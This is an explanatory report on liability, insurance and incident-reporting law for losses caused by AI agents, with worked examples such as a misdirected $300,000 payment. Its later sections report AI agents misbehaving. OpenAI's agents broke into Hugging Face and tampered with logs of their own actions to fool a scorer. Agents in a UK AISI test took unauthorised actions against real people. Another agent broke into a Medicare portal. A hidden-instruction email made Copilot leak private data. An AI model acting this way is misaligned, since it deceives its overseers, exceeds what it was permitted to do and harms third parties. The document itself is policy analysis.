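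A government may also benefit from uncertainty about a company's AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to govern it. The officials also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what the company chose to share. In such a case, neither the company nor the government has much reason to look hard for the cause, and the victims have no access to the evidence.

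## Liability and insurance when an agent causes the loss

The manufacturer's easiest claim is against the supplier that received its $300,000 by mistake. Courts generally make a recipient return a mistaken payment, so the manufacturer would not have to prove that an agent sent the money or that anyone was careless. The manufacturer still owes the right supplier, because paying somebody else doesn't settle a debt. If the recipient has spent the money and gone bankrupt, the manufacturer can pass the loss on only by claiming against the software firm that sold it the agent, the company that provided the model, or an insurer, and each of them will want to know what caused the payment.

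### Duty, breach, causation and loss

Suppose the manufacturer sues the software firm for negligence. It has to prove four elements:

| Element | What the manufacturer must show | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The firm had to take care to protect it from this kind of loss | The loss is only money |
| Breach | The firm was less careful than a reasonable firm would have been | No record of the firm's tests, or a warning that the manufacturer ignored |
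| Causation | Without the breach, the money would probably have gone to the right supplier | No log of why the agent chose the account |
| Loss | It lost $300,000 | Usually none, because the ledger shows it |

American courts often judge breach by the Learned Hand formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats the formula as an upper limit on the care the law can demand. Suppose checking every account number against the invoice would cost $4,000 a year, and without the check the firm has a 3 per cent annual chance of losing $300,000. The expected loss is $9,000 a year, so the firm should have included the check. If the chance were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $3,000 and the firm could reasonably have left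 out the check.

Estimating that chance requires a record of how often the agent makes mistakes. The firm is more likely than its customer to have one, so a missing record usually hurts the customer, but it can hurt the firm too. Herbosch points out that a developer that doesn't monitor its agent may struggle to show it was careful, at least once other evidence suggests it wasn't.

Missing logs do the most damage to causation. Even a well-built agent sometimes makes a harmful error, as Herbosch notes, so proof that the firm built its agent carelessly is not proof that carelessness caused this particular payment. With no log, the manufacturer may have only error rates to rely on:

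probability that carelessness caused the error = (actual error rate − error rate with proper care) ÷ actual error rate

Suppose a carefully built agent would send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, and the agent in this case sends three. The probability that carelessness caused a particular error is (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. An American civil court asks whether causation is more likely than not, so the manufacturer could win its claim. If a careful agent would have sent two payments astray, the probability falls to 33 per cent and the manufacturer gets nothing. On these figures, it can win only if carelessness more than doubled the error rate. Some legal systems, according to Herbosch, require a probability close to 90 per cent, so carelessness would have to make the error rate about ten times as high.

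Courts may also be reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone. They might not need statistics if a log records, for instance, that the agent copied the account number from test data the firm had forgotten to remove.

Medical cases raise the same difficulty, because a patient who received poor treatment might not have recovered even with good treatment. Some American courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. Under a similar approach, the manufacturer would receive $100,000 for a 33 per cent probability instead of nothing. Herbosch favours wider use of this approach but accepts that courts apply it mainly to medical malpractice and that other victims of AI will struggle to benefit.

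The claim becomes harder if two firms supplied the agents and nobody can tell which agent introduced the wrong number. Joint and several liability would let the manufacturer collect the full sum from either firm, but only after proving that both were liable. If all the defendants were careless but only one caused the harm, some American courts make the defendants prove which one it was. The manufacturer would still have to prove that both firms were careless.

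The software firm can also blame the manufacturer for never requiring a second signature. Herbosch doubts that a later party's carelessness will often excuse a developer entirely, because making it easier for someone else to be negligent can itself be negligent. But that carelessness can reduce the damages. If the court assigned 40 per cent of the fault to the manufacturer, the manufacturer could recover at most $180,000.

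### When the only loss is money

A negligence claim may fail before anyone examines the agent's logs, because many courts restrict recovery for pure economic loss. The standard example is the English case Spartan Steel (1972), in which a contractor carelessly cut a power cable and a steelworks had to stop production for the day. The Court of Appeal let the steelworks recover the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on the further batches it would have made that day, because the power cut had not damaged anything it needed to make them.

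The main reason for the restriction is that financial losses can spread without any obvious limit. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 did an estimated $7 billion of harm, much of it to firms that lost a day's business but suffered no property damage. If each of them could sue whoever had been careless, a single mistake could lead to millions of claims. In 2019 the California Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning when it refused to let local businesses recover income lost to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

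Courts often make an exception and allow a claim when the defendant gave careless advice that it knew the claimant would rely on, or when the two had a special relationship. Countries also differ, with French law more open to such claims than German law. But when requests from a stranger's agent crash an airline's booking server, the airline has no relationship with the agent's operator. If the crash damages no equipment or data, the airline may have no claim in negligence even if it can prove whose agent was responsible.

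American product liability law, as Herbosch explains, covers only non-economic harm. A victim that bought the agent, or a service built on it, therefore depends mainly on its contract to recover economic losses.

Software suppliers, including AI companies, commonly write their terms to leave most of the risk with the customer. The supplier disclaims any promise that the output will be accurate and tells the customer to check it. It excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its liability for everything else at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the manufacturer pays the software firm $24,000 a year, the cap would limit its claim to 8 per cent of the $300,000. The firm has probably accepted a similar cap in its own contract with the model provider, so it can't recover much of the loss from the provider either.

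A court may set a cap aside if the supplier committed fraud, and in some places if it was grossly negligent. Evidence that the supplier deliberately switched off its logs could therefore help the manufacturer far more than evidence of an ordinary mistake. A large customer can also negotiate better terms before it signs. For a company worried about deniability, a clause that requires the supplier to keep the agent's logs for two years and hand them over after a loss may be more useful than a higher cap, and the supplier may find it easier to accept.

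### When the defendant blames the AI

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline later refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. It admitted that the chatbot had been wrong, but the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

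The tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), cites the case as an example of a company trying to blame its AI.

Moffatt recovered a purely economic loss under one of the recognised exceptions, reliance on careless information. Attribution was unusually easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and nobody disputed what it had said. The chatbot gave advice and took no action, so the decision only modestly supports a claim over an agent that spends money, and as a small-claims ruling it doesn't bind other courts. Still, the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was answerable for itself,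 and that argument seems no more likely to succeed for a purchasing agent.

California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The rule, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm, which is broad enough to include the model provider, the software firm and a company that merely uses the agent.

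The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted. According to the Senate analysis, no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defence, so the statute was a precaution. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that courts might read the statute as barring any evidence about the AI. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that a defendant may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations.

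The software firm in the purchasing example therefore can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent chose that account by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen such a choice. These arguments are so similar that firms could use foreseeability to revive much of the barred defence. *AB 316* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, and that courts may struggle with this.

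Herbosch has a good answer for most cases, which is that tort law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Anyone who sells a payment agent can foresee that it will sometimes pay the wrong account. The answer is weaker for cases like the Medicare breach, where an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal. Before the incidents of 2026, an operator might plausibly have called that unforeseeable, but that claim would be much less convincing now.

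AB 316 doesn't stop a company from saying that no agent was involved, that the agent belonged to someone else, or that another firm was more at fault. The statute doesn't require anyone to keep a log, and the victim still has to prove causation. It also doesn't change the restriction on claims for pure economic loss, which depends on whether the defendant owed a duty.

### The European Union's product liability rules

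The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) does much more to address missing evidence. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it counts software as a product, so the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

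Suppose a woman in Lyon buys an AI agent to organise her home computer, and it destroys ten years of family photographs. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive helps her in several ways:

1. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the developer to present it in a form she can understand, and can protect trade secrets.
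2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if she shows that the damage came from an obvious malfunction, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
4. If the case is so complex that she would still face excessive difficulty, she need only show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

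The developer can rebut each presumption with evidence. If that evidence is missing, the presumption stands, so the developer benefits less from having no evidence.

There is still a gap, because a developer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, and it may never have kept a log. According to the recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, a product without a logging function should count as breaking a safety rule, but only where another law requires that function. The EU's AI Act requires it for the systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent that tidies photographs is unlikely to be one. The woman would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

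Several other provisions make it harder for companies to pass a victim back and forth. If she can't identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the shop that sold her the product to name one. If the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month, it becomes liable. She can sue the maker of a defective component, such as a model, as well as the maker of the finished agent, and either may have to pay the whole amount. The developer can't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker or another outsider contributed, or by putting an exclusion in its terms. Her three years to sue don't start until she knows, or should know, which company is responsible.

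The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the product causes. The maker of the lift in Matthias's example of the responsibility gap could therefore not avoid liability just because the lift had adjusted itself. The maker might still use the development risk defence, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This standard is demanding because a company can't meet it by showing only that it didn't know about the defect itself.

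Member states may refuse to allow that defence. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Finland's draft law left it out, while nine other countries had chosen to keep it. By August 2026 Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws to implement the Directive, and eight more countries had published bills. The bills also differ on what a court can order a company to disclose. Denmark's would let a court order a company to compile existing information into a new document, such as a timeline of what an agent did, while Finland's would limit the court to evidence that already exists.

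All this would help the manufacturer a great deal if it could use any of it. The Directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Within the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Family photographs that an agent destroys | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A freelancer's laptop, used for work and at home | Yes, because the exclusion applies only to property used solely for work |
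| Client files on the same laptop | No, because any professional use of data excludes it |
| A person's savings, sent to the wrong account | Probably not, as pure economic loss |
| A company's wrecked machine | No, because the claimant is a company |
| The manufacturer's $300,000 | No, on both grounds |

A person can bring a claim under the Directive only against those who make or supply the product. The Directive does not cover a company that merely uses an agent it bought, but it treats a company that develops an agent for its own use as a manufacturer. National contract and negligence laws still apply to the losses the Directive leaves out, but without its presumptions.

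The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 and later withdrew, might have helped here. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and would have presumed causation under certain conditions. The proposal would have worked alongside each country's fault rules instead of setting a fixed list of damage. A company could therefore have used it to claim for pure economic loss only in countries that allow such claims.

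The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. This came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. A business in Europe that loses money because of an agent therefore bears the ordinary burden of proof, without the help that a consumer who loses photographs would get.

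### Whether the law needs to change

Herbosch recommends adjusting tort law for AI rather than replacing it. Many legal scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules, a view he calls technological exceptionalism. He argues that medical cases already involve uncertain causes, and that ordinary products also fail in ways nobody can list in advance. Courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, for which the maker is liable however careful it was. They could also treat keeping logs as part of reasonable care. When they ask whether the developer could have chosen a safer design, they could consider a design without AI.

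His economic analysis, however, departs from current law by favouring strict liability for developers, with two main exceptions. The first is for a customer who knew the risks and chose to use the agent anyway. The second is for AI that brings large benefits to the wider public, because a developer that paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might not build it. In that case he would spread the cost across society, for example through compulsory insurance.

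Under Herbosch's scheme, the manufacturer might well have to bear its own loss. If the software firm had warned that one account number in 200 would be wrong, the manufacturer made an informed choice and was in the best position to add a check. The airline never chose to deal with the travel agency's agent, so Herbosch would be much more willing to see it compensated.

Herbosch's adjustments would do little for victims who lose only money. A broader definition of a manufacturing defect helps a claimant only if product liability covers the loss, and Herbosch notes that in the United States it doesn't cover economic harm. Courts would also have to extend the medical rules on lost chances to other fields, which they have been slow to do. He is right that tort law can adapt, but to cover purely financial harm it would also have to change the restriction on economic loss.

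Others would go straight to strict liability. Renee Henson, in a proposal that Herbosch cites, would extend to AI the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, traditionally applied to activities like blasting with explosives. A victim would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless, so a company could not benefit from losing its test records. The comparison with explosives suits an agent that attacks computer systems better than one that pays invoices.

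Strict liability makes an operator pay regardless of fault, but the victim still has to know who the operator is. Until 20 July 2026 Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its servers, so it would have had nobody to sue even under strict liability. The rule could also encourage concealment, because it raises the cost of admitting a mistake. If admitting a mistake costs an operator $10 million and being caught hiding it costs $5 million more, concealment is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 67 per cent. If strict liability raised the cost of admission to $20 million and the extra penalty stayed the same, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. A legislature that adopts strict liability would therefore also need to increase the penalty for concealment.

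Mukherjee and Chang want courts to reconstruct the part each party played. Their proposal, which they call "operational agency", is to look for human fault in an agent's design and to draw a graph of how developers, deployers, users and agents influenced one another. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was general and lawful, and nobody can sue the agents. The graph is supposed to show which human choices led to the copying, such as a developer's decision to let the agent create others without limits on what they could collect.

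This approach suits the manufacturer's loss better than a rule that holds one party responsible, because several parties contributed. But the graph's accuracy is limited by the records used to build it. If the software firm deleted its logs, an expert would have to rely on the firm's own account or guess, and the firm would benefit from the deletion unless the court drew conclusions against it. Expert fees on both sides could also easily consume much of a $300,000 claim.

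The three approaches differ mostly on who should pay once a court knows what happened. Plausible deniability matters earlier, because it can keep the court from establishing what happened. The Directive's presumptions address that problem, and a legislature could combine them with any of the three approaches. It would have to set the conditions carefully, since an innocent firm can lose its logs too. If the conditions were too loose, a company that had suffered an ordinary database fault might use the presumptions to make its software supplier pay.

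### How the cause decides insurance cover

If the manufacturer has insurance, it may be able to recover its money without suing anyone. But insurers sell separate policies for different risks, so the choice between "fault", "attack" and "AI" can determine whether any of them pays. Policies vary, but the manufacturer might find itself in one of these positions:

| Cause of the wrong payment | Policy most likely to pay | Likely dispute |
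|---|---|---|
| An outsider used a stolen login | Its own crime or cyber policy | Whether its security met the policy's conditions |
| A forged invoice fooled the agent | Its own crime policy | Whether the fraud has to deceive a person |
| The supplier's software had a fault | The software firm's professional liability policy | Whether the firm is legally liable |
| The agent picked the wrong account | The same policy | Whether the policy excludes AI |
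| Nobody knows | Possibly none | Who has to prove the cause |

The outcome of the last dispute depends on how the policy is written. The policyholder normally has to prove that its loss falls within the cover, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If a policy covers only listed causes, such as theft by an outsider, a manufacturer that can't establish the cause gets nothing. An "all risks" policy covers every cause it doesn't exclude, so an insurer that can't establish the cause normally can't rely on an exclusion to refuse the claim.

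Merck, the American drug company, had all-risks property insurance when NotPetya struck in June 2017. NotPetya was malicious software that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, and the US government attributed it to the Russian military. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government or its agents.

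A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. The appeals court read the war exclusion as requiring some kind of military action. An attack that reached a drug company through accounting software did not qualify, even if a government was behind it. The insurers still in the case settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear it. The insurers had unusually good evidence of who was responsible, but the exclusion they relied on had been written with conventional war in mind.

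Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks. The exclusion must cover at least those attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. Each policy must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Under model clauses written for the market, the first test is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located has named who was responsible. If it hasn't, the insurer can rely on a reasonable inference.

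A public accusation can therefore leave a victim without insurance cover. A government might also have diplomatic reasons, unrelated to the insurance policy, to name a state or avoid naming one. The incidents at the UK AI Security Institute were far too small to trigger the exclusion, but if a government's AI agent one day did serious damage by accident, the victim and its insurer would have to argue over whether an accident can count as a state-backed attack.

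The newest exclusions concern AI itself. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. These policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the clauses would seldom affect a purely financial loss like the manufacturer's. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for any use of AI, meant for policies covering managers and professionals. If the software firm's professional liability policy contained such an exclusion, the firm would have no cover for the manufacturer's claim and might be unable to pay it.

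Such exclusions often apply to losses "arising out of" AI, and American courts tend to read that phrase broadly. It plainly includes an agent sending money to the wrong account, and probably includes a failure of model-written code. Whether it includes an outage caused by people rushing out a patch for a flaw that AI found is much less clear. Senator Warner's explanation of the banking outages, which sounds like a defence of AI, could give an insurer an argument for refusing a claim, while a bank that blamed an ordinary software bug would avoid the question.

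A company whose policy covers software faults but excludes AI has an incentive to record an agent's mistake as a software fault. If its staff know that an agent caused the loss, the claim is fraudulent. If nobody looked closely, the company can make the claim in good faith, and the insurer has to prove that an agent was involved, using logs that only the company and its suppliers could have kept. An insurer can protect itself at each renewal by requiring the company to keep those logs as a condition of cover.

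## Incident reporting and independent investigation

An insurer that makes a company keep logs will use them to settle that company's claims. It has little reason to publish what it learns, and it doesn't see the claims that other insurers handle. If the software firm that sold the manufacturer its purchasing agent investigates the $300,000 loss instead, it will decide which records to keep, how far back to look and what to name as the cause.

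An outside body can order a firm to preserve its records before anyone knows what they contain, publish its own finding on the cause of the loss, and compare the loss with similar losses at other companies.

Comparing incidents can reveal shared features, as two from July 2026 show. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while attempting hacking exercises, a few of which may have been impossible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22 per cent. Later that month, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against real people. AISI found that in some runs a misconfigured prompt had wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. Agents in both incidents also left messages for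 one another.

Either organisation could have treated the impossible task as a local mistake, but anyone who reads both accounts has a reason to ask other companies what their agents do with tasks they can't solve. Two cases don't prove a pattern, and AISI's agent sometimes misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed. An outside body can ask other companies about this only if it hears about the incidents, and several recent laws require companies to report some of them.

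### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that market AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of frontier models, which are also the largest and most capable.

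| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice |
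| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms | A major computer-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it; fuller reports follow | The firm's financial regulator | 17 January 2025 |
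| SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same as in California | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system probably caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the incident. These rules give a company that would rather not know about an incident another reason not to investigate.

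Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules shortly beforehand. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the postponement covers the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Since the reporting duty concerns only those systems, it will have little or no practical effect until the new dates.

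The American trigger is narrower than its name suggests. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
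3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53, California's law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's definition instead, so it still has a billion-dollar threshold.

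### Three losses and five duties

The manufacturer's payment, the interruption at Amazon involving its coding tool Kiro, and the intrusion at Hugging Face were all economic harms. The five duties would require very little of this to be reported to an authority.

| Duty | $300,000 payment | Kiro outage | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, once it applies | No | No | No |
| Article 55 | Very unlikely | No | Arguable |
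| DORA | No | Very unlikely | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | Arguable, because of the agents' deception |
| RAISE Act, if it had applied | No | No | Arguable, for the same reason |

Paying invoices isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Even if it were, the manufacturer's loss would fit poorly under "serious harm to property", because the $300,000 went to somebody else and wasn't damaged. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats serious harm to property as damage that stops a thing from serving its purpose, and says the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price.

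DORA doesn't apply to a manufacturer, and the bank's systems worked as they should. A bank whose own agent made the same mistake would be closer to having to report it. An incident is major under DORA if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion or meets at least two of a set of thresholds. These include a loss of more than €100,000, which the payment would exceed, and an effect on customers in two or more EU countries.

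Amazon restored its billing tool after the Kiro outage, so the disruption was reversible, and few banks would count a tool for viewing bills as a critical service. The Commission's draft lists temporary downtime as an example of a malfunction, which must be reported only if it leads to one of the serious harms. An agent that destroyed a bank's transaction records might trigger a report, because the draft counts the loss of essential records as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. Amazon had none of these duties in December 2025, and the public learned of Kiro's involvement from the press.

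OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026, but SB 53 requires a report for loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The remaining provision covers deception. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that reviewed the agents' behaviour, told Forlini that the agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions to convince an automated scorer that they had solved the exercises honestly. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. It is less clear that the scorer was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", or that fooling it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

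Europe's reporting duty for general-purpose models may fit better. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed and which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, an unreleased prototype led the attack, and it is uncertain how far the duty covers models that a company uses only internally.

High thresholds make sense for laws about catastrophes, because an emergency office doesn't need a report on every misdirected invoice. But they can exclude smaller losses that add up to a large total. If the software firm's agent lost $300,000 at each of 3,334 manufacturers, the combined loss would exceed $1 billion, though no single payment would come close. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of the same kind should count as one incident or many. Under DORA, two or more incidents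 within six months that share an apparent root cause already count together towards its thresholds.

The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, which applies to some manufacturers, comes closer to covering ordinary economic harm because severe financial loss to an important company can make an incident reportable. But NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, and an authorised payment to the wrong account may compromise neither.

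### Where a bank would record an agent's mistake

The DORA form will be the main official record of many losses at European financial firms. The European Commission's draft says the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems for credit scoring and insurance pricing to report only breaches of fundamental rights where an equivalent reporting duty, such as DORA's, applies.

The form offers five broad root causes, none of which is an AI agent's action: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external events. A bank whose agent paid the wrong account could reasonably choose system failure because the software matched two names incorrectly, process failure because nobody required a check, or human error because a clerk had approved the payment. If a stranger's agent overloaded the bank's servers, the bank might call it an external event. If the bank's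 own agent broke into another system to finish a task, "malicious actions" would describe the effect but also imply that someone intended harm, which may not be true.

A firm can choose several causes and describe the sequence of events in its own words, so a careful bank can still report what its agent did. But a regulator can't use the categories to count how many incidents agents caused, and two banks may file identical mistakes under different headings. Investigators would lack a reliable base rate for incidents caused by agents.

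Much of this would be fixed if the form also asked whether an AI agent took any of the steps that led to the harm. The possible answers would have to include "suspected". Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification, used in a public database of AI incidents, that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". That approach would suit a form that a firm fills in within hours of a failure.

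### What an investigator needs to see

Knowing that an agent was involved doesn't explain why it failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation that trace an accident through a chain of causes. They separate three kinds of factor, which the missing payment can illustrate:

| Factor | What it covers | Possible finding | Record that would test it |
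|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training, standing instructions and the software around the model | The software cut off the ends of long supplier names | Change log, and a copy of that version |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | Two suppliers had similar names, and the agent had no payment limit | The supplier list and permissions as they stood that night |
| Cognitive error | A failure to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent received both names but treated them as one supplier | The agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions |

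All three findings could be true of the same payment, and each identifies something a different party can fix. The software firm can stop cutting off names, and the manufacturer can set a limit. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable failure, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators should treat it as a lead to check against other records.

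A 2025 case shows how little outsiders can conclude without these records. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, disclose private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and published an advisory. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public information that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious email. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these two failures may need different fixes.

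Ezell and colleagues divide the records by sensitivity. An incident report should name the exact model and system version, the settings, and the tools the agent could use, with logs that leave out private details. The version lets investigators group incidents that involve the same product. The company should keep the rest and produce it on request, including:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with times and session identifiers;
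- what each tool did, any errors it returned, and its state before, during and after the agent used it;
- how the agent obtained its access;
- what changed in each new version of the system.

Investigators may also need to run the same version again, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to arrange secure access to the system itself.

It is harder to decide how long to keep these records. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules, while some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions, a group that would include the manufacturer's agent.

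Preserved logs are of limited use if engineers alter the system before investigators examine it. Under Article 73, a provider that has reported an incident must inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that changes the AI system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft lists software updates, edited log files and disabled monitoring tools as possible changes. The provider doesn't need permission, so it could still repair a dangerous system quickly. The rule would help less if a company restarted its servers before anyone suspected an agent, because the company would not yet know of a reportable incident.

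### Three ways to investigate

| | METR and Redwood, on OpenAI's agents | AISI, on its own tests | US air-accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with its staff | All of its own records | Wreckage, flight recorders, company records and witnesses, with subpoena power |
| Scope | 7 to 13 July 2026 | All 122 runs, and an audit of earlier tests | Whatever may have contributed, including the regulator's conduct |
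| Independence | Outside researchers, invited by OpenAI | None so far; a review by METR is planned | A federal agency separate from the aviation regulator |
| Publication | A 91-page analysis | A summary and a technical report | A probable cause and a public file of evidence |

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unusually good access by sharing the models' raw reasoning. The researchers found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and not to steal the answers to their exercises, as many people had assumed. The agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any exercise. A company that believed the mistaken account might hide its answers better without fixing the actual cause. The review also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

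METR said OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". That seems fair for the access but less so for the scope. OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but their review was not set up to examine why managers had missed the warnings. OpenAI covered the alert and the outage in its own report, but Forlini notes that this report left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents. There may have been good reasons to start with the busiest week, but the organisation under review should not set the dates alone.

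AISI investigated itself and was frank about its mistakes. It had given agents open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, so its security team noticed the traffic through general monitoring. Organisations that want to protect themselves rarely volunteer such details. Readers still can't tell what AISI may have overlooked, which is presumably why it wants METR to conduct an independent review. The two were still working out the scope when AISI published its account, and the review will be more useful if it covers AISI's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour.

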